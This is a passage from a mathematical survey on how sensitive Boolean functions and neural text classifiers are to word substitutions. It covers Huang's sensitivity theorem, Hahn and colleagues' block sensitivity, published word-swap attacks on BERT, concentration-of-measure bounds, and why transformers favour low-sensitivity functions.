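for every Boolean function. The proof treats the $2^n$ strings as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two strings that differ in one bit. Huang showed that any set containing more than half of the corners includes one with at least $\sqrt{n}$ neighbours in the set. To do so, he gave each edge a plus or minus sign in such a way that the matrix of signed edges, multiplied by itself, equals $n$ times the identity matrix. Half of its eigenvalues are then $\sqrt{n}$ and half are $-\sqrt{n}$. By a standard theorem, the part of the matrix belonging to any set of more than half the corners also has an eigenvalue of at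 least $\sqrt{n}$, and no eigenvalue can exceed the largest number of neighbours. Earlier results had already linked this statement about cubes to sensitivity. The best exponent lies somewhere between 2 and 4, and the question was still open when Chakraborty and Gál (2026) published *Nearly Tight Bounds on the Block Number of Boolean Functions*.

The theorem is of limited help when testing a single text, because it compares the largest values over all strings. At a single string, the sensitivity can be 0 while the block sensitivity is large. Ambainis and Sun describe an older construction by Rubinstein that shows this. With 100 bits, flipping any one bit of the all-zeros string leaves the output unchanged, but flipping both bits in any of 50 separate pairs changes it.

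### From bits to sentences

A bit has one alternative, while a word has thousands, most of them absurd in context. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, therefore replaced the question of whether a change can flip the label with a measure of how much the label varies over plausible replacements. They wanted to explain why some classification tasks are harder than others, so their $f$ is the task itself, the function that gives each text its true label on a scale from −1 to +1. For a group of positions $P$ in a text $x$, they define

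$$s(f,x,P) = \operatorname{Var}\big(f(X) \mid X \text{ agrees with } x \text{ outside } P\big),$$

where likelier texts $X$ carry more weight. If the labels are −1 and +1, and a share $p$ of the replacements leads to a positive text, this variance is $4p(1-p)$. It is 0 when every replacement leads to the same label and 1 when they split evenly. A group whose replacements flip the label one time in ten contributes 0.36.

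The block sensitivity of the text is then the largest total that any division into non-overlapping groups can give:

$$bs(f,x) = \max_{P_1,\dots,P_k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} s(f,x,P_i).$$

This variance-based version averages over replacements but takes the worst case over ways of dividing up the text, so it combines the average-case and worst-case views that recur throughout the subject.

Two examples from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, show how context affects the variance. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", a language model replaced one adjective with "brilliant", "charming", "stylish" and similar words. All of them kept the sentence positive, so the variance at that position was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" ranged from "bleak" to "beautiful", and the variance was 0.58.

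We learn little about the first sentence by replacing single words, because few people would write "a boring, witty, seductive movie". Replacing a longer stretch can still turn it negative, as in "a farce of ideas squanders this movie". Hahn and colleagues found a block sensitivity of 0.93 for this sentence, which has one sensitive group, and 1.88 for the second, which has three. The second figure is below three because each group contributes at most 1, and less if its replacements rarely flip the label.

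The second sentence is more sensitive because it mixes praise with negative words. SST-2 includes human ratings for the phrases within each sentence, and the second sentence has three positive and five negative phrases, while the first has no negative ones. Across 445 sentences, sensitivity was higher in those with a more even mix of positive and negative phrases, while sentence length made no significant difference.

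### Estimating the sensitivity of a task

The true labels and probabilities of all possible sentences are unknown, so Hahn and colleagues used two models to estimate them. XLNet, a language model that can fill gaps in any order, supplied ten replacements for each group. RoBERTa, trained on the task, labelled the resulting texts.

Trying every group would still take too much computation, because a text of $n$ tokens (words or word fragments) has $2^n$ of them. The researchers tried runs of up to eight neighbouring tokens and combinations of seven longer segments, at most $8n + 256$ groups in all. For a sentence of 25 tokens, that is 456 groups instead of 33.5 million. Leaving out groups can only lower the estimate. On 20 short sentences where a full search was possible, it raised the average estimate from 1.35 to 1.59, but the two methods ranked the sentences almost identically, with a correlation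 of 0.95.

The estimates covered 15 tasks. Simple text classification, such as judging the sentiment of a review, had low block sensitivity, mostly below three per text. The highest averages came from tasks that require reasoning. One of these is RTE, where the task is to decide whether a passage implies a given statement. For a passage about Steve Jobs resigning from Apple and the statement "Steve Jobs worked for Apple", the estimated block sensitivity was five, meaning that changing any one of five separate groups of words could flip the answer. For example, replacing "Apple" with "Google" in the statement flips it.

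Hahn and colleagues then compared these averages with the performance of three kinds of model. They measured performance as error reduction, the share of mistakes a model avoids compared with always guessing the most common label. The correlation between a task's block sensitivity and error reduction was −0.71 for a model that averages word embeddings, −0.82 for an LSTM that reads the text in both directions without pretraining, and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for RoBERTa. The simpler models did worse on more sensitive tasks, and large-scale pretraining seems to remove most of that disadvantage. The correlations are based on few tasks, but replacing XLNet with a second language model gave similar values of −0.66, −0.76 and −0.07.

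Within SST-2, all three models still made more mistakes on the more sensitive sentences, although RoBERTa was the most accurate of the three on them.

### Checking the estimates with people

RoBERTa may change its label where a person would not. For example, one of the flips in the sentence above came from "a painfully funny ode to bad movies", which RoBERTa labelled negative but could easily be praise. If such errors were common, the high figures for RTE might come from a brittle model instead of a sensitive task.

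Hahn and colleagues tested this by asking people to label the altered texts behind the estimates for 60 SST-2 sentences and 30 RTE items. RoBERTa matched the most common human label 85% of the time on SST-2 (with XLNet first trained on film reviews) and 72% of the time on RTE. A single human annotator matched it 92% and 79% of the time, about seven points more often than RoBERTa on each task. Block sensitivity recalculated from the human labels correlated with the original estimates at 0.85 on SST-2 and 0.91 on RTE.

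The human figures for RTE were lower than RoBERTa's, which suggests that the model changed its answers somewhat too readily. RTE was still clearly more sensitive than SST-2. People also marked 11% to 18% of the altered texts as making no sense, so XLNet's replacements were not always plausible.

In a second experiment, 30 people looked for separate parts of a text that they could rewrite to flip its label. They found more in RTE than in SST-2. They also found more in texts with high estimated sensitivity, but only about 6% more rewrites for each additional unit of sensitivity. The human counts and the estimates were unlikely to match closely, because people counted possible changes, while the formula also accounts for how probable each change is.

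### A limit for models that average local features

The poor results of simple models on sensitive tasks have a partial explanation in a theorem that Hahn and colleagues proved. It applies to any model of the form

$$f(x) = h\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i(x_i,\dots,x_{i+k})\right),$$

which computes a feature vector from each small window of text, averages the vectors, and passes the average through a final function $h$. The number $k$ is the width of the window. It is 1 for a model that averages word embeddings, and the filter width for a convolutional network with average pooling. Let $C$ be the greatest length of any feature vector and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of $h$, a ceiling on how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. Then, however long the text,

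$$bs(f,x) \le 2L^2C^2k^2.$$

The proof follows the effect of changing one group of positions. A group of $|P|$ words affects at most $k|P|$ of the $n$ windows, so two texts that differ only in that group have averages at most $2Ck|P|/n$ apart. The final function multiplies this distance by at most $L$. Since a variance is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws,

$$s(f,x,P) \le \tfrac12 L^2\left(\frac{2Ck|P|}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{2L^2C^2k^2|P|^2}{n^2}.$$

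The group sizes add up to $n$, so their squares add up to at most $n^2$, and summing over the groups gives the bound.

The sum of squares reaches $n^2$ only when one group covers the whole text. If every group is a single word, the squares add up to $n$, and the same argument gives a limit of $2L^2C^2k^2/n$, which shrinks as the text gets longer. Individual words therefore have less influence on such a model in a long review, provided that $L$ and $C$ stay small.

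That condition is a serious restriction. With $k = 1$ and $L = C = 1$, the block sensitivity cannot exceed 2, so the model can't represent parity on a long string, whose block sensitivity is $n$. But if training raises $LC$ to 10, the limit becomes 200, which a 200-word text could not exceed anyway because each group contributes at most 1. Another restriction is that the limit can grow with the length of the text. This happens with the toy classifier, which adds up its word weights instead of averaging them. Writing it in this form requires an $h$ that multiplies by $n$, so $L$ grows with $n$.

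LSTMs have no such limit and can represent parity exactly, but in practice they tend to learn less sensitive functions. When Hahn and colleagues trained LSTMs on artificial functions of 7 to 15 bits, the LSTMs fitted the low-sensitivity functions perfectly in relatively few steps. After 100,000 steps, they still did little better than chance on the most sensitive ones.

### Sensitive tasks and fragile models

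A task has high block sensitivity when many plausible edits change the *true* label. Hahn and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from vulnerability to adversarial examples, which change only the classifier's label and may be texts that nobody would naturally write. High block sensitivity therefore doesn't imply that a task's classifiers are easy to attack. For example, a classifier that switches to negative on "a painfully bleak ode to bad behavior" is correct. A perfect classifier would be exactly as sensitive as the task, and any less sensitive classifier must be wrong on some of the edited texts.

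Low sensitivity is also poor evidence of a model's quality. When Hahn and colleagues used the LSTM instead of RoBERTa to label the RTE texts, the estimated sensitivity was about 0.5 for every input. The LSTM's accuracy on RTE was no better than guessing, so its answers were stable because it had not learned which words matter. A classifier that labels every film review positive is useless, but its sensitivity is 0 because no substitution can change its answer. On a collection with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its robust accuracy is 50%, well above the 10.3% that BERT kept under TextFooler.

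This measure also differs from an attack in its choice of replacements. XLNet's replacements include opposites, whereas an attacker's should all preserve the label. Calculating the same variance over true synonyms would measure something closer to fragility, because the true label would stay fixed and only the model's answer could vary.

### Measures of a particular model

When the allowed substitutions are fixed, a real classifier's sensitivity at one text is easy to count by running the classifier once per swap. Doing this for thousands of reviews takes a lot of compute, and it becomes impractical if any word in the vocabulary can be a replacement.

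Gradients offer a cheaper estimate. The gradient of a score with respect to a word's embedding gives the direction and rate at which the score changes when the embedding moves slightly. If $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the embeddings of a word and its replacement, the change in the score is approximately

$$\nabla_{e_{\text{old}}} \text{score} \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}).$$

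One forward and one backward pass give the gradients at all positions. Scoring each possible swap then requires only a dot product of two vectors. Hahn and colleagues also point to work by Datta and others on a related quantity, the fastest rate at which a model's predicted probabilities can change around an input. That work finds that this rate predicts how strongly word substitutions affect the classifier.

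The estimate is exact for the toy classifier, whose score is a plain sum. In a deep network it can be badly wrong, because a swap moves the embedding a finite distance and the gradient may change along the way. The label can therefore flip even when the gradient is small. Suppose a classifier uses the logistic function to turn a raw score of 5 into a probability of 0.993, and a swap lowers the raw score to −1. The probability falls to 0.27, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.04 because the curve is nearly flat at 5.

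Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, combine gradients with actual runs of the classifier. They noticed that many successful attacks alter only one word. Among TextFooler's successes against BERT, this was true of 49% on short film reviews and 17% on news stories. They therefore defined the flip capability $\kappa(w)$ of a word $w$ as the share of correctly classified texts that the word can flip by replacing some other word. Averaging over the vocabulary $V$ gives a score for the whole classifier,

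$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\kappa(w),$$

which is the share of all pairs of a text and a word in which the word flips nothing, wherever it goes. This is a worst case over positions but an average over texts and words. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a classifier with $\rho = 0.9$ would still have an average of 3,000 words per text that could flip it.

An exact calculation for 10,000 sentences of 30 words would take about nine billion classifier runs. Xu and colleagues instead rank the possible swaps by their estimated effect, run the most promising ones, and stop after a fixed number of consecutive failures. They then try words that have already flipped many other texts. This search can miss flips, but every flip it finds is real, so it underestimates $\kappa$ and overestimates $\rho$, just as a weak attack overestimates robust accuracy.

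Both numbers are computed without regard to meaning. If replacing "funny" with "awful" changes the classifier's label, that counts as a flip, even though the label should change. The researchers add checks on fluency and meaning only when they use the numbers to build an attack, which tries the 50 words with the highest $\kappa$ in every position. The attack flipped 93.5% of the film reviews by changing one word in each, while TextFooler flipped 72.4% by changing as many words as it needed. Adding examples with single-word changes to the training data raised $\rho$ by about 14% on two classifiers and reduced the attack's success rate by 30.4% on one and 21.2% on the other.

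*SMAB* (Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues, 2025) also estimates the sensitivity of individual words, mainly to avoid the exponential computation needed to calculate Hahn and colleagues' measure exactly. It treats the estimation as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm divides a limited number of trials between options that have done well so far and options about which little is known. The method gives each word a local sensitivity within a sentence and a global one that combines many sentences.

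Using these values to guide a language model that writes adversarial texts raised the attack success rate by 15.58%. In a separate method that trains a model to paraphrase, adding sensitivity to the reward gave a 12.00% improvement over earlier approaches. Pandey and colleagues also report that sensitivity can stand in for accuracy when no labelled data exist, which would help anyone who deploys a classifier on new material. However, the classifier that calls everything positive shows why sensitivity can't stand in for accuracy for every model.

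Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, use "sensitivity" for something else again. They protect a classifier from misspellings by putting a word recogniser in front of it, a small network that guesses which word the writer intended. For a sentence $s$ with misspelled versions $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$, they measure

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#\,\text{distinct inputs that reach the classifier}}{n}\right].$$

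If a spelling corrector turns 50 misspellings of a sentence into five different sentences, its sensitivity is 10%. The attacker has five texts to try on the classifier instead of 50.

Pruthi and colleagues compared three ways of handling a word that the recogniser doesn't know. The recogniser can pass the word on as typed, consult a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or substitute the neutral word "a". Without a recogniser, BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences was 90.3% on clean text and 45.8% when an attacker could make one character edit.

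| Treatment of unknown words | Words recognised wrongly | Sensitivity | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on as typed | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Consult a larger recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| Substitute "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

The recogniser with the most errors gave the best protection because it left the attacker the fewest options, but it also discarded information. In paraphrase detection, substituting "a" overwrote correctly spelled names and lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 84%. A recogniser that returned "a" for every word would have the lowest possible sensitivity, but its output would give the classifier no information about the text. Sensitivity doesn't take the classifier's label into account, so it counts an attacker's options without showing whether any of them works.

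| Measure | Average or worst case | Cost | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at a text | Worst case over replacements, one position at a time | One run per allowed swap, 1,600 for a long review | Finding single-word flips |
| Block sensitivity at a text | Worst case over groups of positions | Exponential in the length of the text | Theory, and very short texts |
| Variance-based block sensitivity (Hahn and colleagues) | Average over plausible replacements, maximum over groupings | Ten runs for each of up to $8n+256$ groups | Judging how hard a task or text is |
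| Gradient size | Neither, since it describes only very small changes | One forward and one backward pass | Ranking swaps before testing them |
| $\rho$ (Xu and colleagues) | Worst case over positions, average over texts and words | Billions of runs if exact, far fewer with a guided search | Comparing classifiers and finding words that flip many texts |
| Bandit estimate (Pandey and colleagues) | Per sentence, or combined over many sentences | Avoids the exponential search over groups | Guiding attacks, estimating accuracy without labels |
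| Share of distinct inputs (Pruthi and colleagues) | Average over sentences | Runs of the word recogniser only | Choosing a defence against misspellings |

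## What sensitivity implies about vulnerability, and what it does not

If only allowed substitutions count toward sensitivity, a single substitution can change the classifier's label for a text exactly when its sensitivity at that text is at least 1. Most published figures are averages over many texts, which support much weaker conclusions about vulnerability.

### From an average to a share of vulnerable texts

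Suppose a classifier has an average sensitivity of $S$ over texts of $n$ words, and one swap can flip a share $V$ of those texts. Each text in that share has between 1 and $n$ positions where a swap flips it, and every other text has none. The average therefore lies between $V$ and $nV$, which gives

$$\frac{S}{n} \le V \le S.$$

If $S$ exceeds 1, the upper limit is 100%. For 20-word texts with $S = 0.4$, one swap can flip between 2% and 40% of the texts. The share is 2% if the vulnerable texts flip at all 20 positions, and 40% if each has only one weak position. The toy classifier from the first section has $S = 1$ over its eight texts, with three positions that can change, so $V$ must lie between 33% and 100%. It is 75%, because only the two texts with both "funny" and "warm" keep their label under any one swap.

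Average sensitivity can rank two functions in the opposite order to their vulnerability. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, discuss majority, which returns 1 if a string has more ones than zeros, and a function that returns the first bit. On 101 bits, one flip can change the majority only if the string has 50 or 51 ones, which is true of about 16% of strings. In each of these strings, flipping any one of 51 bits changes the result, so the average sensitivity is about 8. The first-bit function has an average sensitivity of only 1, but flipping the first bit changes its output on every string.

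$V$ is therefore worth measuring directly. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measure it for bit strings in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, where they call it the critical sample ratio. They describe it as a weaker version of sensitivity, which is fair as a description of complexity, but $V$ is more useful than sensitivity to anyone worried about an attacker who can make one edit.

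$S$ alone still gives a lower bound on accuracy under substitution. If the substitutions never change the true label, the share of texts that a classifier gets right under every single swap is at least its clean accuracy minus $S$. For a classifier with 90% clean accuracy, that share is at least 88% if $S = 0.02$, but the guarantee drops to 50% if $S = 0.4$. This bound requires $S$ to count a position whenever any of its substitutes flips the predicted label. Many researchers instead average over random replacements. With $v$ equally likely substitutes per position, a single substitute that flips the prediction then adds only $1/v$ to the count, so the upper limit on $V$ rises from $S$ to $vS$. With eight substitutes per position, the guarantee at $S = 0.02$ falls from 88% to 74%.

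Average sensitivity is a better guide to random changes than to changes chosen by an attacker. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard bound for uniformly random strings of bits: if noise flips each bit independently with probability $p$, the output changes with probability at most $pS$, where $S$ is the average sensitivity. If the flips are made one position at a time, the string remains uniformly random after each step, so each position contributes at most $p$ times the rate at which flipping it changes the output. Those rates add up to $S$. With $S = 0.4$ and $p = 0.05$, the output changes at most 2% of the time, while an attacker who chooses a single bit may succeed on up to 40% of strings. For language the bound is only a rule of thumb, because a film review with randomly swapped words is usually less natural than the original, and the classifier may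 be more sensitive to changes in unnatural text.

### Flips that a low score can hide

When sensitivity at a text is zero, no single swap can flip the prediction, but a combination of swaps still can, as the toy review showed. Yang and colleagues found such cases in real classifiers by trying every combination of up to four swaps on a sample of texts. The table shows the share of texts that no combination could flip. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

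| Texts | Classifier | 1 swap | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR sentences | LSTM | 64.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| MR sentences | BERT | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| IMDB reviews | LSTM | 84.4% | 68.0% | 54.5% | too slow |
| IMDB reviews | BERT | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | too slow |
| SNLI pairs | LSTM | 43.1% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| SNLI pairs | BERT | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

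BERT's sensitivity was zero on 80% of the MR sentences, but two swaps were enough to flip a quarter of those.

If two swaps together flip the label, making them one at a time must change the label at one of the steps, so some text along the way has a sensitivity of at least 1. In the toy example, that text is "an amusing, warm film". Zero sensitivity at *every* reachable text would therefore prove that no combination of swaps can flip the label.

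A low average sensitivity over the reachable texts does not prove that no adversarial example exists. For example, if a text has 20 positions with two word options each, there are 1,048,576 combinations. If exactly one of them flips the label, it has a sensitivity of 20, each of its 20 neighbours has a sensitivity of 1, and all the others have a sensitivity of 0. The average is 40 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.00004.

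Measures that average over replacements, like Hahn and colleagues' variance of $4p(1-p)$, can also miss single-word flips. An attacker needs only one substitute that flips the label, but one among 1,000 equally likely substitutes ($p = 0.001$) gives a variance of about 0.004, and an estimate based on ten random replacements would miss it 99% of the time. If every word in a 200-word review had one such substitute, the review's sensitivity would be 200, but the variances of the separate words would add up to only 0.8.

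The problem is the length of the list. With eight substitutes and the original word, all equally likely, even one substitute that flips the label gives a variance of $4 \times \tfrac19 \times \tfrac89$, or about 0.40. A lower variance over the whole list therefore rules out a flip at that position. Variance would be a reasonable test for single-word flips if calculated over short lists of true synonyms, but not over everything a language model might suggest.

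### Errors that are close by but rare

Yang and colleagues set out to measure how many word swaps it takes to flip a text's label and how common these flips are. They define a text's safe radius as the largest number of swaps that can never flip its label. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the radius, since a flip with five swaps means the radius is at most four, and a complete check gives a lower limit.

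To tighten the upper limit, they designed an attack that flips predictions with as few word swaps as possible. At each step it keeps several promising versions of the text, whereas a greedy attack keeps one. It then looks ahead to find the position whose substitutes would do the most damage to those versions. All the attacks in their comparison used the same lists, with up to five substitutes per word, and could change at most a quarter of the words. This attack flipped BERT's prediction on nine in ten IMDB reviews and changed 2.9% of the words on average, while TextFooler flipped 71.4% and changed 8.5%.

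The complete check showed that 61.5% of reviews withstand any three swaps. The two limits are therefore fairly close for many reviews, but narrowing the gap further is slow. Proving that one review withstood every combination of three swaps took 6,448 seconds on average, or nearly two hours.

To find out how common the errors are, the researchers drew 5,000 random versions of each text, with up to a quarter of the words changed, and counted how many kept the correct label. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of size $N$ gives an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true share with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

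$$N > \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

About 4,800 random versions of a review are enough to estimate the share that keep the correct label to within 2.5 percentage points, with 99.5% probability. For 90.66% of the IMDB reviews, more than nine in ten random versions kept the correct label. If the reviews in the two experiments were comparable, at least 80% of reviews passed this test and were also successfully attacked.

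The random test is hard because versions with many swaps far outnumber versions with few, so most draws change nearly as many words as the limit allows. BERT still usually gave the right answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes of the kind a classifier would make on some texts if writers chose among synonyms at random. This would explain why a model that is so easy to attack works well in practice.

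However, their threshold of nine in ten gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If the classifier gets 10% of a review's versions wrong, 22 random attempts will find one of them with a probability of 90%. If it gets 1% wrong, reaching the same probability takes about 230 attempts, fewer than TextFooler typically needs. An attacker needs a guided search only when errors are much rarer than 1%.

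### Whether errors have to be close

Some theorems suggest that no classifier can avoid errors near most inputs. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) considered any classifier that mislabels 1% of strings of $n$ random bits. They proved that for long strings, an attacker who can flip about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits can reach an error from half of all strings, and one who can flip about $2.34\sqrt{n}$ bits can do so from 99%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 and 234 flips.

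The proof starts with the arrangement of errors that is hardest to reach. By a known theorem, this is a ball, such as the set of all strings with more than a certain number of ones. The number of ones in a random string has a mean of $n/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. If the errors are the 1% of strings with the most ones, they begin about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so a string with the mean number of ones needs $2.33 \times \sqrt{n}/2$, or about $1.17\sqrt{n}$, more ones to become an error. In any other arrangement, the errors are at least as close to half of the strings.

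Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended this to strings of any symbols, words included, provided that each position is independent of the others. If errors make up a share $\varepsilon$ of all texts, the share of texts within $b$ changes of an error is at least

$$1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 200-word texts and an error rate of 8%, roughly BERT's on IMDB, 26 word changes are enough to turn at least half of the texts into ones the classifier gets wrong. Better accuracy hardly helps, since the number rises only to 33 at an error rate of 1% and to 54 at one error in a million. These results show only that the errors exist, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find them in polynomial time.

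It is realistic to assume that a text classifier has a constant error rate, but not that words are independent, because drawing each word separately produces gibberish. Real texts form clusters, for which the theorem can fail. For example, a collection could contain equal numbers of recipes and match reports, with every recipe differing from every match report in at least 100 words. If a classifier made all of its mistakes on recipes, an attacker limited to 26 word changes could not turn any match report into one of the misclassified recipes.

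The theorem also lets the attacker put any word in any position, so "good" can become "terrible" and the true label can change. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions of error, which compare the new prediction with the old prediction, with the true label of the original text, or with the true label of the altered text. All three agree if the classifier was right about the original text and the changes preserve the true label. They can disagree when changes are unrestricted, and the theorem uses the third. For example, twenty-six changes could turn a sincere rave into a sarcastic complaint that the classifier labels positive. This counts as an error under the theorem, but it isn't an adversarial example because the true label has changed. Diochnos and colleagues also caution that such results don't yet cover the distributions behind practical data.

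Real attacks also need far fewer changes than the theorem allows. Yang and colleagues' attack flipped nine in ten reviews with about 4.5 swaps on average, even though it was limited to near-synonyms. Concentration can't explain this, because it is also consistent with a classifier that withstands 20 swaps on most texts.

Independence does hold among the versions of a single review, because an attacker chooses one word from each list without regard to the others, as the theorem requires. If 1% of the versions of a 200-word review are errors, at least half of the versions lie within 33 swaps of an error, and 99% lie within 43. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the original review is this close to an error. The classifier learned from texts that people wrote, so the original may well lie further from an error than a random version does.

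### Why transformers lean towards low sensitivity

Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that, in a transformer without layer normalisation, changing one symbol of an $n$-symbol input changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by $n$. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) restates the result and explains its limits. The result follows from the way attention weights each word in proportion to $e^a$, where $a$ is the word's score. If the scores have a fixed maximum, every word's share of the weight must eventually shrink as the text grows.

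A high-scoring word loses most of its weight only in a long text. If one word scores 8 points higher than all the others, it receives $e^8/(e^8+199)$, or 94%, of the weight in a 200-word review. Its share falls to 0.3% only in a text of a million words.

Layer normalisation, which standard transformers include, weakens the limit further. It divides each vector by its own standard deviation and so can magnify small differences. A small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator prevents division by zero. Kövér and colleagues show that for any $\varepsilon$ above zero the influence of one symbol still shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but their bound contains a factor of up to $(1+1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})^{2L}$ for a network of $L$ layers. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and 12 layers, this factor is about $10^{60}$, so although the bound holds at every length, it is too large to rule anything out for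 a film review.

A transformer with layer normalisation can represent parity, but training hardly ever finds a solution that works on long strings. Hahn and Rofin explain that transformers with very sensitive outputs are brittle, so tiny random changes to their weights turn them into quite different functions. They prove that, for long inputs and wide networks, the average squared change in the output is at least roughly $S/2n$, where $S$ is the average sensitivity and $n$ is the input length. This bound is one half for parity, where $S = n$, but only 0.0025 for a classifier with one weak word in every 200-word review. The theory therefore explains why transformers avoid functions in which a large share of the words matter at once, but it gives hardly any reason to expect them to avoid functions with the one weak word an attacker needs.

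Kövér and colleagues study the full distribution of sensitivity over all strings instead of the average. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has at least $N^{(D-1)/2L-5}$ strings of length $N$ with zero sensitivity, for all sufficiently large $N$, where $D$ is the network's width and $L$ is its number of layers. For BERT, with width 768 and 12 layers, the exponent is about 27. At 200 bits, the bound exceeds the total number of strings, so the theorem can't apply. At 1,000 bits, it would guarantee about $10^{81}$ insensitive strings out of $10^{301}$, a tiny fraction.

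The same theorem implies that transformers must fail on the first-bit function once inputs are long enough, because that function has no insensitive strings. In the experiments, however, transformers learned it reliably at moderate lengths, so they can learn a function even when one edit can flip its output on every input.

Bhattamishra and colleagues found clear signs of the bias in artificial tasks. They drew ten million small LSTMs with random weights and found that about one in 30,000 computed parity on five bits, while none of ten million random transformers did. They then trained both types of model on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both learned to reproduce the labels, but the transformers learned less sensitive functions. They did not see this difference between the trained models on two collections of film reviews, SST and IMDB.

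### Whether low sensitivity brings robustness

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, did find a difference on language tasks. They trained RoBERTa and an LSTM from scratch to recognise paraphrases, then added random noise to the embedding of one word at a time. On the MRPC dataset, the noise changed 0.2% of RoBERTa's predictions and 15% of the LSTM's. On QQP, a set of question pairs, it changed 3% and 9%. Bhattamishra and colleagues had tried noise of the same strength on film reviews, so the conflict is probably due more to the task or the training than to the method of measurement.

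Vasudeva and colleagues also report that lower sensitivity goes with better robustness, but their evidence comes from images. Transformers were less sensitive than convolutional networks and more robust to added blur, artificial fog and other image degradation. That difference could have many explanations, so the researchers also trained one transformer to be less sensitive, and its accuracy on degraded images improved. This is good evidence that sensitivity matters for random damage. It does not carry over to word substitution attacks, which choose substitutions to fool a particular classifier, because the image degradation was not chosen to fool any particular network. The paper's theorem has the same limitation, since it bounds the chance that random noise changes the output.

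Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, argue that average sensitivity is the wrong measure of simplicity and propose noise stability in its place. Sensitivity changes one input at a time, while noise stability disturbs all of them together. For an input $X$ of independent, normally distributed numbers, they form a noisy copy $Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is fresh noise of the same kind and $\rho$ sets how closely the copy resembles the original. The stability of a function $f$ is then

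$$\operatorname{Stab}_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\,f(Y)].$$

If $f$ returns −1 or +1, its output changes with probability $(1-\operatorname{Stab}_\rho(f))/2$, so a stability of 0.98 means the output changes 1% of the time.

A measure that changes all the words at once can detect pairs of substitutions that counting single swaps misses. Redrawing all three words of the toy review at random produces both "amusing" and "tepid" a quarter of the time, which flips the label. But the measure is still an average, so the one bad combination in a million from the earlier example would barely change it. Haris and colleagues also report benefits for training rather than defence. Rewarding stability during training reduced the time that networks needed to generalise by about 35% on artificial tasks and 75% on predicting text.

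A preference for simple functions can also cause mistakes. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on strings in which random noise had flipped some of the bits after the labels were assigned, then tested them on clean strings. The transformers did well on sparse parity and on majority over an odd number of bits, where the best guess from noisy data is the true function. For most of the 3,200 random functions in a further experiment, the best guess from noisy data was less sensitive than the true function. Transformers typically learned this simpler function and made mistakes on clean data.

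In one case the researchers chose a function for which the simple solution was hardly any better on noisy data. The transformers still learned the simple solution until the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded sensitivity. The added term worked only within a narrow range of settings, and Peters and colleagues note that natural data may not contain enough noise to cause the effect. If it did, a sentiment classifier trained on badly transcribed reviews might become less sensitive by learning to ignore "not", and so misclassify reviews that depend on that word.

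### Why BERT can still be attacked

BERT's weakness is compatible with a bias towards low sensitivity because influence is spread very unevenly across words. Haris and colleagues measured how strongly each of 256 tokens affected the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, a small model from Google. Only five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they accounted for at least half of it. Most random edits will have little effect on such a model's output, since they fall on words that hardly matter. An attack that ranks words by importance targets the influential ones.

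The attacker can also combine swaps that are harmless individually, as in the toy example. Random swaps rarely add up this way because some raise the margin and others lower it, while an attacker keeps only those that lower it. BERT's average of about 4.5 swaps on IMDB is consistent with this, as is the fact that 87% of reviews withstand any single swap.

Yang and colleagues' results on SNLI show that models can rank differently on robustness to random swaps and to chosen ones. BERT was more robust than the LSTM to random swaps on all three tasks, including SNLI, but a single chosen swap could flip BERT's prediction on 71% of the SNLI pairs, compared with 57% for the LSTM. The sentences are only about eight words long, and the answer often depends on one word, so a model that has learned the task well has to react to small changes. Some of the flips may even be correct, because a loose synonym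 in such a short sentence can easily change whether one sentence follows from the other.

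## Bounding the change per edit: Lipschitz constants and derivative bounds

An average over texts or substitutions can't prove that a particular text is safe, but a ceiling on how far one edit can move the margin can. Suppose that no single edit, made to any text within the attacker's reach, moves the margin by more than $G$. An attacker who makes $k$ edits one after another then lowers the margin by at most $kG$, so the prediction cannot flip as long as

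$$k < \frac{m(x)}{G}.$$

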